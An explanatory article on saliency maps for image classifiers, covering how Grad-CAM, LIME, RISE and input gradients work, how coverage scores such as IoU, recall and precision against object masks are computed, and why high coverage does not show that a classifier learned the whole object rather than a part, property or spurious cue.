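# Whether High Saliency Coverage Shows That an Image Classifier Learned the Whole Object

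## Image classifiers, saliency maps and object masks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to every label on a fixed list, such as "wolf", "husky" or "tennis ball". The label with the highest score is its prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what in a picture produced a given score. Researchers therefore compute saliency maps, which show how important each pixel or region of a picture is to the score for one label. People usually view a saliency map as a heat map laid over the picture. If someone has also marked where the object lies, a coverage score can measure how well the salient region matches the marked one. A high score can look like evidence that the classifier has learned the object itself.

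A sign that a classifier has learned the object would be useful because a classifier can rely on the background instead. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photos through the early layers of Inception, a network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to the output. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

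"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes an experiment to test whether people would notice a deliberately bad classifier. The 27 participants were graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photos with saliency maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

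### How a classifier learns from labels

The snow rule came from ordinary training. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard method. Each training example pairs a picture with a label, which is a single number that stands for the class. The network passes the picture through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind most relevant here, the early layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to some pattern, and its responses form a grid, called a feature map, that roughly records where the pattern occurred. The last layers combine these grids into one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

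A loss function then compares the probabilities with the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one picture comes to

loss = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the network gave to the correct label y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. A procedure named backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each of the network's adjustable numbers, and gradient descent moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus did this with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, 128 images at a time. They went through the whole set 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

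That formula has no term for location, so any pattern of pixels that raises p(y) on the training pictures lowers the loss, whether the pattern is part of the wolf or the ground under it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the ambiguity with a toy case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when shape and location were no longer linked. A person would have classified by shape, but neither the training pictures nor the usual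 test on held-out pictures of the same sort can show that shape is the intended rule, since all three rules fit both.

The toy network was fully connected. The design of a convolutional network would have prevented this particular shortcut, but photographs offer many others. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that detects only grass can identify cows fairly well, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more photographs does not by itself remove such opportunities for shortcuts.

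In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) added a white square, five pixels on a side, to the top left corner of every automobile photo in a training set of cats and automobiles. The classifier scored 98.0% on test photos with the marker and 63.0% on test photos without it. A classifier trained on clean photos scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it.

### Four ways to make a saliency map

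Each of the four methods below takes a trained classifier, one image and one label, and leaves the classifier unchanged. S is the classifier's score for that label.

**The input gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a simple case. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would be that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but very close to any given picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation supplies these in a single pass. Training uses it to ask how the loss depends on the network's numbers; here the network stays fixed and the pixels take their place. Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, so the method drops the signs and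 keeps the largest:

M(i, j) = max over r of |∂S/∂I(i, j, r)|

I(i, j, r) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j for colour r, and M is the map. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted M as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, even though they had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes or outlines.

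**Grad-CAM.** The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where they expected filters to respond to things like object parts and where the grid still preserves position. The first step gives each feature map one weight, the average of the score's derivatives over all positions in that map:

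αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the response of filter k at grid position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. A filter whose responses push the score up gets a positive weight, and one whose responses push it down gets a negative weight. The second step adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero (the operation ReLU):

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

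Suppose two filters have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their responses are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8, and the map shows 1.8. Where their responses are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, and the map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only the evidence for the label, and negative regions probably belong to some other class in the picture.

The result is a coarse grid. For AlexNet and VGG, two networks common at the time, it has 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells. This produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures. The map shows where the picture contains patterns that, on balance, raise the score for the chosen label, so different labels can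 give different maps. On a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" falls on the cat and the map for "boxer" falls on the dog.

**Occlusion and random masking.** A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. To test whether a classifier identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The map shows how much that probability drops when each patch alone is hidden. On a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball".

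Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once, at random. They draw a small grid of cells and switch each cell on with probability p, then enlarge the grid to a little more than the size of the picture, with soft edges, and crop it at a random offset. Multiplying the picture by this mask darkens the cells that are off. They run the classifier on the masked picture, note the score, and repeat with N masks. The importance of a pixel is close to its average score over the masks that left it visible:

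R(i, j) = (1/(N·p)) Σₙ S(picture × maskₙ) · maskₙ(i, j)

RISE uses masks made of coarse cells because switching single pixels on and off at random can make the score jump erratically, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. It measures something slightly different from the grey square test, namely how high the score tends to be when a pixel is visible and a random part of the rest is hidden. In one example, a network also assigned the label "cow" to a photo of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

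**LIME.** The students in the wolf experiment saw maps of this kind. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally it fits a weighted sum to the results:

S ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

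Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and likewise for the other patches. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. To keep the answer readable, Ribeiro and colleagues used a standard selection procedure to choose a limited number of patches, ten in their example with the Inception network, and fit the weights for those alone. The map colours each patch by its weight, which shows how much the patch adds to the score in pictures close to this one, assuming that the effects of the patches simply add up. The researcher also chooses what fills a hidden patch, and *LIMEtree* (2020) later questioned the role of snow in the husky photo for that reason, using a model with many classes.

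Two methods can thus give different maps for the same classifier and picture without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these differences to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces an absent feature and which altered pictures count as neighbours of the original. A separate question is whether a given map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the output depends on.

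### Object masks and who draws them

Checking whether a saliency map lies on the object requires knowing where the object is. An object mask is the set of pixels that a person or a program has marked as the object. The most precise masks follow the object's outline. A simpler form is the bounding box, an upright rectangle around the object, which can be stored as four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. A box includes some background unless the object is an upright rectangle. A round ball fills about 79% of the tightest box around it, and a dog with its legs apart would typically fill less.

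Masks also differ in whether they separate objects of the same class. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, so two sheep that touch form a single region marked "sheep". Instance segmentation gives each sheep its own mask. Birchfield's textbook describes both kinds, along with the COCO dataset, which has about 330,000 photos with labels for 80 object categories. Petsiuk and colleagues tested their saliency maps on datasets including COCO and the older PASCAL VOC.

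Human annotators usually draw the reference regions in such comparisons, as Petsiuk and colleagues note. An annotator marks the animal in the photo without considering how any classifier processes it. Programs can also draw masks, and some of these are networks trained on human outlines. Simonyan and colleagues instead made masks from their own saliency maps. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's, then used a segmentation program to extend the object region from there. They added the segmentation step because the map might capture only the part of an object that most distinguishes it, and a simple saliency cut-off would then miss the rest.

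In the wolf experiment, the maps highlighted the snow, and most of the ten students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it. Suppose the maps had instead highlighted nearly every pixel of each husky and almost nothing outside its outline. Any coverage score would then be high. Would that show that the classifier had learned the husky, meaning that its output depends on the muzzle, ears, legs and coat and on how they fit together, or could a classifier that relies only on the muzzle, the coat colour or some unidentified cue in the same pixels reach the same score?

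## What coverage scores measure

Few saliency maps fit an object as neatly as the imagined map of the husky. A map may cover the whole object and much of the background, or stay on the object but miss most of it, so it can do very well on one coverage score and badly on another. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) defines three scores that distinguish these cases. Each compares the set of pixels in the object mask, G, with the set of salient pixels, S. A researcher chooses a saliency cut-off, and S contains the pixels at or above it. For LIME, S consists of the pixels in the patches with the largest positive weights.

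GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|

SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Here |G| is the number of pixels in G, G ∩ S contains the pixels in both sets, and G ∪ S contains the pixels in at least one of them. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is recall, the share of the object that the salient pixels cover. Saliency coverage (SC) is precision, the share of the salient pixels that lie on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical.

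High saliency coverage (SC) means only that the salient pixels stay on the object, so a small patch on a dog's nose can achieve it. The name is easy to confuse with high GTC, which means that the salient region covers most of the object. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* uses "coverage" the opposite way, for recall, and uses "spill" for the part of the salient region that lies outside the mask, so a spill of 30% corresponds to an SC of 0.7. Readers therefore need to know which ratio the researchers computed to interpret a claim of high saliency coverage.

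### A worked example

Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000 in all, with a dog that occupies 2,000 of them.

| Salient set | Salient pixels on the dog | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pixels, all on the dog | 400 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 pixels, including the whole dog | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 pixels, most of them on the dog | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| The entire image | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

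The 400 pixels might be the dog's snout. The 4,000 pixels cover the dog and an equal area of lawn. The 2,000 pixels are roughly those that a slightly misplaced silhouette of the dog would cover.

Dividing GTC by SC gives |S| / |G|, so the two scores are equal exactly when the salient set and the object are the same size. It also follows that a salient set smaller than the object cannot have a GTC above |S| / |G|, however well placed it is. IoU adds nothing to the other two scores, because

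1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

For the misplaced silhouette this is 1.25 + 1.25 − 1 = 1.5, which gives an IoU of 0.67. The formula implies that IoU can never exceed the lower of the other two scores. IoU is hard to interpret alone because the formula gives 0.2 for both the snout and the entire image.

### Two scores that need no cut-off

A cut-off throws away most of what a saliency map contains. The in-object share avoids this by adding up the saliency values themselves:

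in-object share = (sum of M over the object mask) / (sum of M over the whole image)

M is the saliency map. If the map has negative values, researchers usually count only the positive ones.

Suppose the 400 snout pixels in the dog picture each have a saliency of 1.0, the other 1,600 dog pixels 0.1, and the 8,000 background pixels 0.05. The dog's values add up to 560 and the background's to 400, so the in-object share is 560/960, or 0.58. Like SC, this share is a precision, and it does not depend on how the saliency is spread over the object. If the snout pixels kept their values and every other pixel dropped to zero, the share would rise to 1.0.

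*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes an even simpler measure, the pointing game, which counts an image as a hit if the most salient pixel lies inside the object mask. The score is the share of images that are hits. The dog picture is a hit, and it would still be one if the rest of the map were noise, because the pointing game uses only one pixel per image.

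For that reason, Li and colleagues added a score, SC with the cut-off fixed at half the map's maximum. They computed both scores for seven saliency methods on photos from COCO and PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM did well on both. RISE, the random masking method, was among the best at the pointing game but scored lowest on the SC measure. Li and colleagues suspect that the classifier's scores are unreliable on randomly masked pictures because these look too unlike ordinary photographs. There may also be a simpler reason. The RISE formula gives a pixel that doesn't affect the classifier's score the average score over all the masked pictures, which is above zero. If this average is more than half the map's maximum, a cut-off at half the maximum includes the whole background, unless the researcher first subtracts a baseline.

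Li and colleagues used these scores to grade saliency methods. They assumed that a well-trained classifier bases its predictions on the object itself, so a good map should highlight the object. Someone who takes a high score as evidence that the classifier relies on the object has to assume instead that the map is right, and the score cannot justify both assumptions at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a poor score may be due to either the classifier or the saliency method and does not show which. They also write that a good saliency map need not cover the entire object, since a classifier may rely on only a few small regions.

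### Patterns among correct predictions

Boggust and colleagues tested their scores on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, with photos of dogs and vehicles from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The object mask was a bounding box, and the salient set was the five LIME patches that most raised the classifier's score. They sorted the photos by their own scores and found a few recurring patterns, four of which involve photos that the classifier got right.

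Boggust and colleagues call a correct prediction "human aligned" if its IoU is high. In their example, a trailer truck, almost every pixel in the box was salient. The label somewhat overstates what the score measures, because the box marks where the truck is, and people may not need to see all of it to recognise a truck. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion of limitations. A person may need only a dog's face to know that a photo contains a dog, and may need to see the ice rink to know that a round black object is a hockey puck.

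Boggust and colleagues call high saliency coverage (SC) with low ground truth coverage (GTC) a "sufficient subset". In their example, the box encloses a whole tractor, but LIME highlighted only the tyre. They offer two interpretations, and the scores are the same under both. The box may include more than is needed to recognise a tractor, or the classifier may be relying on a feature that was enough for this photo and will fail on others.

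The reverse combination, high GTC with low SC, is called "context dependent". In one photo, the salient set included a streetcar and the tracks under it. Using the tracks may be reasonable because streetcars run on them, but a classifier that needs the tracks could fail on a streetcar in a museum. Boggust and colleagues flag such photos for further investigation.

The last pattern, "sufficient context", is a correct prediction with low IoU. For example, the classifier labelled a photo "snowmobile" when the salient region was a helmet. IoU can also be low when the salient pixels are on the object. The tractor tyre would have a low IoU, as the snout does in the worked example. SC is high for the tyre and low for the helmet, so it distinguishes the two cases.

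Wrong predictions can also have high scores, because a saliency map can fit an object closely even when the classifier misnames it. A photo of a truck clearing snow, labeled "snowplow", had a high IoU although the classifier called it a pickup. A moped that the classifier called a motor scooter also had a high IoU, but it is a weaker example because those labels are nearly synonyms, and the error may be more the dataset's than the classifier's.

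No fixed number defines "high" in any of these patterns. Boggust and colleagues set the boundary based on the distribution of scores for the saliency method and cut-off in use, so a GTC that counts as high in one study may be ordinary in another.

### What changes a score when the classifier does not

The cut-off has the most obvious effect on the scores. In the dog picture, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves only the snout, with an SC of 1.0 and a GTC of 0.2. Lowering it to 0.08 adds the rest of the dog but no background, and both scores become 1.0. At 0.01 the whole image is salient, so GTC stays at 1.0 and SC falls to 0.2. A researcher could therefore classify the same map as "sufficient subset", "human aligned" or "context dependent", depending on the cut-off.

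Boggust and colleagues tested how the choice of cut-off affects scores on real saliency maps of vehicle photos. Some cut-offs depended on the saliency values, such as the mean or one or two standard deviations above it. Others kept a fixed share of the pixels, from the top 5% to the top 75%. As the cut-off became stricter, saliency coverage rose while ground truth coverage and intersection over union fell. The researchers advise comparing scores only under the same cut-off rule.

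Cut-offs that keep a fixed share of the pixels also make the scores depend on object size. Keeping the top 25% of a 10,000-pixel image always gives 2,500 salient pixels. Whatever the classifier or map, GTC then cannot exceed 0.31 if the object has 8,000 pixels, and SC cannot exceed 0.2 if it has 500. Boggust and colleagues consider such cut-offs acceptable when the objects are all similar in size, as in standardised medical images. For other collections, they prefer a cut-off based on the saliency values or on the classifier's behaviour. One method of the second kind restores the input piece by piece, most important first, until the classifier predicts with high confidence.

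Coverage scores also depend on the saliency method. Boggust and colleagues found that continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM's blobs, often score higher than the scattered dots that input gradients tend to produce, and they advise against comparing scores from different methods.

Somani and Prasad found large differences when they applied nine saliency methods to one ResNet-50 with fixed weights. On photos of 200 bird species, the average IoU was 0.72 for Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.48 for LIME and 0.31 for KernelSHAP, which also works by hiding patches. The ranking also changed with the images. Occlusion scored 0.48 on the birds, far below Grad-CAM, but 0.66 on underwater scenes, where Grad-CAM scored 0.55. Someone who saw only the KernelSHAP score for the birds could reach the opposite conclusion about the same network from someone who saw only the Grad-CAM++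 score.

Somani and Prasad's figures for PASCAL VOC also show how much scores depend on the details of measurement. They give Grad-CAM an average IoU of 0.70, but elsewhere in the paper they report that it covers only 50–60% of the object on average. IoU cannot be higher than recall, the share of the object covered, for the same two sets, so the figures must rest on different masks, cut-offs or ways of averaging. They measured recall against masks that a segmentation program had drawn.

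A bounding-box mask can give a lower or higher score than an outline mask. If the salient set matches a round ball exactly, every score is 1.0 against the ball's outline, but GTC is 0.79 against its bounding box. If the salient set fills the box instead, SC is 0.79 against the outline but 1.0 against the box, even though the classifier may have used the background in the corners.

A bounding box can contain other objects as well as background. Boggust and colleagues show a photo of two whippets sitting in a shopping cart, with the label "shopping cart". The classifier predicted "whippet", and the salient pixels were on the dogs' faces. The photo still has a high SC because the dogs are inside the cart's box. An outline of the cart alone would have given an SC close to zero.

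### Chance and central position

Even a salient set that has nothing to do with the classifier will overlap the object somewhat. To find out how much, let the image have N pixels and choose k of them at random, with every pixel equally likely. Each chosen pixel has a probability of |G| / N of lying on the object, so the expected number on the object is k × |G| / N. Dividing by k gives the expected SC, and dividing by |G| gives the expected GTC:

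expected SC = |G| / N

expected GTC = k / N

If the salient pixels are chosen at random, the expected SC is the object's share of the image, which is 0.2 for the dog, however many pixels are chosen. The expected GTC depends only on the number of salient pixels, and is 0.04 for 400 pixels and 0.4 for 4,000. The object's share of the image is also the chance that a random guess succeeds in the pointing game, and the in-object share for a map with equal saliency everywhere.

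An SC of 0.8 is four times the chance level for the dog in the example, but it equals the chance level for a close-up in which the dog fills 80% of the frame. Close-ups will therefore produce a higher average SC than photos of distant animals, even if the saliency maps are meaningless in both.

These are averages, and single pictures can be far from them. If the 400 random pixels are scattered, SC will be between about 0.16 and 0.24 in 95% of cases. But salient pixels usually form clumps, and a single clump placed at random will quite often fall entirely on the dog or entirely off it. A few pictures in any collection will therefore have an SC near 1 by luck, which is enough to make a handful of impressive examples weak evidence.

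The calculation also assumes that objects are equally likely to be anywhere in the picture. Because they are not, a map that always highlights the middle can score higher. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *READ* while testing a new saliency method for video classifiers. Their test set was 300 short clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. They scored four saliency methods and two controls that ignored both the clip and the classifier. One control was random, and the other always put the highest saliency at the centre of the frame.

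| Map | Pointing game | IoU | In-object share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Centre control | 0.70 | 0.32 | not reported |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients adds up the input gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. MambaLRP passes the classifier's score backwards through the network layer by layer, and READ traces the final score to patches of the video in a single forward pass. For the IoU column, Trędowicz and colleagues counted the most salient quarter of each clip as salient.

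The centre control beat Layer-CAM on both available scores. It tied with Integrated Gradients at the pointing game and beat it on IoU, where even the best method was only 0.03 ahead of the control. The gap is narrow partly because the boxes are large. The random control's scores imply that they fill nearly half of the frame, and a salient set limited to a quarter of the clip could then reach an IoU of only about 0.55, even with perfect placement.

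Trędowicz and colleagues say the centre control succeeds because the annotated objects tend to be near the middle, and they take this as a reason to test faithfulness as well as location. Their figures are for video with generous boxes, so they do not apply to still photographs with tight outlines, where a fixed central blob would probably do worse. How much worse depends on the dataset, and the control takes almost no compute to run. There is no centre-control figure for the in-object share, so it is unclear how much of READ's 0.86 comes from central placement.

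### Finding the object is a different task

Many of the methods and scores above are also used in weakly supervised localization, where the goal is to cover the whole object. Outlining a bird by hand takes much longer than labelling a photo "bird", so researchers try to find the bird's extent using only such labels. A common procedure is to train a classifier, treat its saliency maps as rough masks, and train a segmentation program on those masks. For this purpose, a map that shows only the beak fails, even if the classifier used only the beak.

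In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) distinguish between explaining a prediction, which means finding the small cues that separate one class from another, and localization, which means finding the object's full extent. Their method, CALM, replaces the last layers of a network so that it has to assign its evidence to positions in the picture. For picture x, it computes p(y, z | x), the probability that the class is y and that the cue for recognising it is at position z. A class's saliency map consists of that class's values at all positions.

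In a photo of an Afghan hound, the map for "Afghan hound" misses part of the dog. That is reasonable, because ImageNet has 116 dog breeds and the network needs whatever sets this one apart. To get the whole dog, Kim and colleagues added up the maps for a set Y of related classes:

p(Y, z | x) = sum of p(y, z | x) over all y in Y

Different breeds have different distinguishing parts, so the sum of the maps for all 116 breeds covers the whole dog. The sum for all 1,000 ImageNet classes also covers things that are not dogs. On a dataset of 200 bird species, summing the maps for all the species raised CALM's localization score from 52.5% to 65.4% without changing the network or its predictions. On ImageNet, the score rose only from 62.5% to 62.8%.

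To test whether their maps found the cue, Kim and colleagues took pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts and counted only those parts as correct. A fish crow and a Brandt cormorant, for example, differ in the head and wing. They then subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the difference picked out those parts. The version of CALM that scored best on this test, with 34.3%, was the worst of the three methods compared at covering whole birds before the maps were added up, with 52.5%. A second version, trained differently, scored 27.3% on the cue test and 61.3% on whole birds. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 29.6% and 61.1%. The comparison is rough because the cue test used one network design, while the whole-bird scores are averages over three.

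Somani and Prasad argue that a saliency map can be faithful to a classifier without covering the whole object. If a classifier recognises a bird by its belly, a map that highlights only the belly explains the classifier correctly but makes a poor mask. They also show that much of a mask's accuracy can come from outside the classifier. They combined the maps from several saliency methods, turned the result into points marked as object or background, and gave the points to SAM2, a general segmentation program that they did not retrain. The resulting masks had an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on complete outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this result to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps rather than to the maps themselves.

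Researchers can also get fuller maps by adding a loss term that rewards the network for spreading its saliency over the object. Somani and Prasad note that this changes how the classifier makes its predictions. The fuller map therefore describes a different classifier, and its high GTC is partly a result of the added term.

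## What it would mean for a classifier to have learned the whole object

Suppose a classifier that labels photos of vehicles is trained on photos from a city where every taxi is a yellow car with a lit roof sign and "TAXI" in large letters on its doors. Taxis there usually wait at the kerb of a shopping street. The classifier labels new photos of these taxis correctly. It may have learned the whole taxi, but there are at least five other possible explanations for its success.

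### Six accounts of one classifier

A toy formula for each account shows exactly how the accounts differ, although real networks compute nothing this simple. Each formula gives a "taxi" score between 0 and 1.

On the whole-object account, the classifier relies on the car's parts and their arrangement, taken together. Suppose the parts are the wheels, doors, windows, headlights and roof sign:

score = A × (number of parts present) / 5

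A is 1 if the parts are in their usual places and 0 otherwise, so A is 0 for a heap of taxi parts.

On the one-part account, the score is 1 if the roof sign is visible and 0 otherwise. On the any-part account, the score is 1 if the photo shows at least one of the roof sign, the lettering on the doors and the taxi's special licence plate. An any-part classifier responds to more of the car than a one-part classifier, but it never needs two parts at once.

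The classifier could also rely on a property spread over the object. Under the paint account, the score is the share of the bodywork that is yellow. Under the street account, the score is 1 if the surroundings look like a shopping street, and the car does not affect it.

Finally, the classifier may combine several of these cues:

score = 0.5 × paint + 0.3 × sign + 0.2 × street

Each cue has a value between 0 and 1. Mixtures like this are probably common in practice. Boggust and colleagues mention a correctly classified photo of a cab in which both the cab and the street were salient.

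All six formulas give a score of 1 to an ordinary photo of a taxi from this city. As with the stars and moons, success on such photos therefore cannot show which account is true. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Location, completeness and reliability

People who ask whether a classifier has learned the object often confuse three distinctions. A feature can lie on the object or off it. It can be the whole object or only a part or property of it. It can be reliable, meaning that it is also correlated with the label outside the training data, or spurious. If we know one of these things about a feature, we can infer little about the other two.

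| Feature and label | Location | Completeness | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sign, "taxi" | On the object | One part | Fairly reliable |
| Yellow paint, "taxi" | On the object | One property, over most of the surface | Spurious |
| Water, "ship" | Off the object | Does not apply | Often reliable |
| Snow, "wolf" | Off the object | Does not apply | Spurious |

The roof sign is a small part of the car but a fairly good guide to taxis, although some driving schools and delivery firms also use roof signs. Yellow paint covers nearly all of the car, so a faithful saliency map for a classifier that relies only on the paint would cover nearly all of it too. But the paint is still a single property, and it doesn't help identify taxis in a city where they are black.

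Water is a good cue for ships because few photos show a ship in dry dock, but a photo of water may not contain a ship. Suppose that a collection of 1,000 photos has 100 that show ships, 95 of them on water, and another 300 that show water without a ship. Then 95% of the ships are on water, but only 95 of the 395 photos with water, or 24%, contain a ship. A classifier could do well by using water to help it tell ships from lorries, but one that relied on water alone would also label the 300 photos of empty water as ships.

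A cue outside the object can even be the best one available. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a burning match. The flame can be so bright that the matchstick is unrecognisable, and the flame is then the main evidence that the photo contains a matchstick.

### What counts as spurious

Researchers disagree about which of these distinctions "spurious" should refer to. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses the word mostly to distinguish features by location. It defines core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the fingers in photos of sticking plasters.

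They adopted this wording after an earlier one failed. In their first studies, they told paid online workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Under the revised wording, the limbs count as core. Singla and Feizi also offer a formal version, in which the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known, but they call it incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

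In the final study, workers looked at highlighted regions and decided whether each was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. The last two answers counted as spurious. A worker who saw a taxi's yellow doors highlighted would presumably answer "main object", so the paint would count as core. The procedure therefore cannot flag a spurious cue that lies on the object. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may also miss cues with no visible location, such as gender or race.

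Some taxis have no roof sign, so the sign does not clearly fit a definition that requires core features to "always" be part of the object. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) calls the usual definition "a bit vague" and extends core features to anything that looks like part of the object, even if it is not always there. The paper does this to account for generated images. If an image generator draws a gymnast with three legs, all three count as core.

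*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from the task instead. Someone first decides which features are relevant to the task, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, even if it is perfect. In the survey's example, a classifier sorts birds into land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the task is to judge by the bird, but the bird is spurious if the task is to judge by the habitat. By the same reasoning, the street would be the relevant feature for a city planner looking for places where taxis wait.

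The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, water birds spend more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of water birds. In the taxi example, the correlation with yellow paint is of the first kind, because the city's taxis really are yellow.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious features by what a classifier learns as well as by what the data contain. In the paper's terms, a feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. The feature becomes spurious when a classifier picks it up as a feature of the class, and harmful when it is enough to trigger the label with no object present. For example, a bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's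 training photos of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Classifiers labelled photos of feeders "hummingbird" even when there was no bird, including photos of bees on a feeder.

The roof sign's category depends on the definition. It is a core feature if the test is whether it belongs to the car. Under Neuhaus and colleagues' definition, it is a correlated feature, because delivery cars can have one too, and it becomes spurious once the classifier uses it.

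Whether a feature is core or spurious can also depend on the label. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that one feature, probably mountains, was core for the labels "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts flowers as core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how 287 machine learning papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. Only 12 (4%) used the standard statistical definition, that the relationship is not causal. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other complaints were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%) and that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one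 reason.

The statistical definition would not settle the taxi case either. Bell and Wang point out that a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both, so brightness could predict the tide fairly well, even though changing the brightness would not change the tide.

Below, a spurious feature is one that goes with the label in the training data but not reliably outside it, whether the feature is on the object or off it. A drawback of this definition is that it depends on where the classifier is used, since yellow paint is reliable on the next street but spurious in the next city.

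### Two senses of "latent"

Here, "latent feature" means a cue in the data that predicts the label but that nobody has named or annotated. The term can also mean a hidden representation in the network, which is a pattern of values in the layers between the picture and the scores.

Hidden units and cues are easy to confuse because researchers use hidden units to look for unnoticed cues. Singla and Feizi used a network with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. For each class, they selected the five units that contributed most to the score on average, and showed people the five images that activated each unit most strongly. People could then name anything those images had in common, such as a wire fence in photos of cougars.

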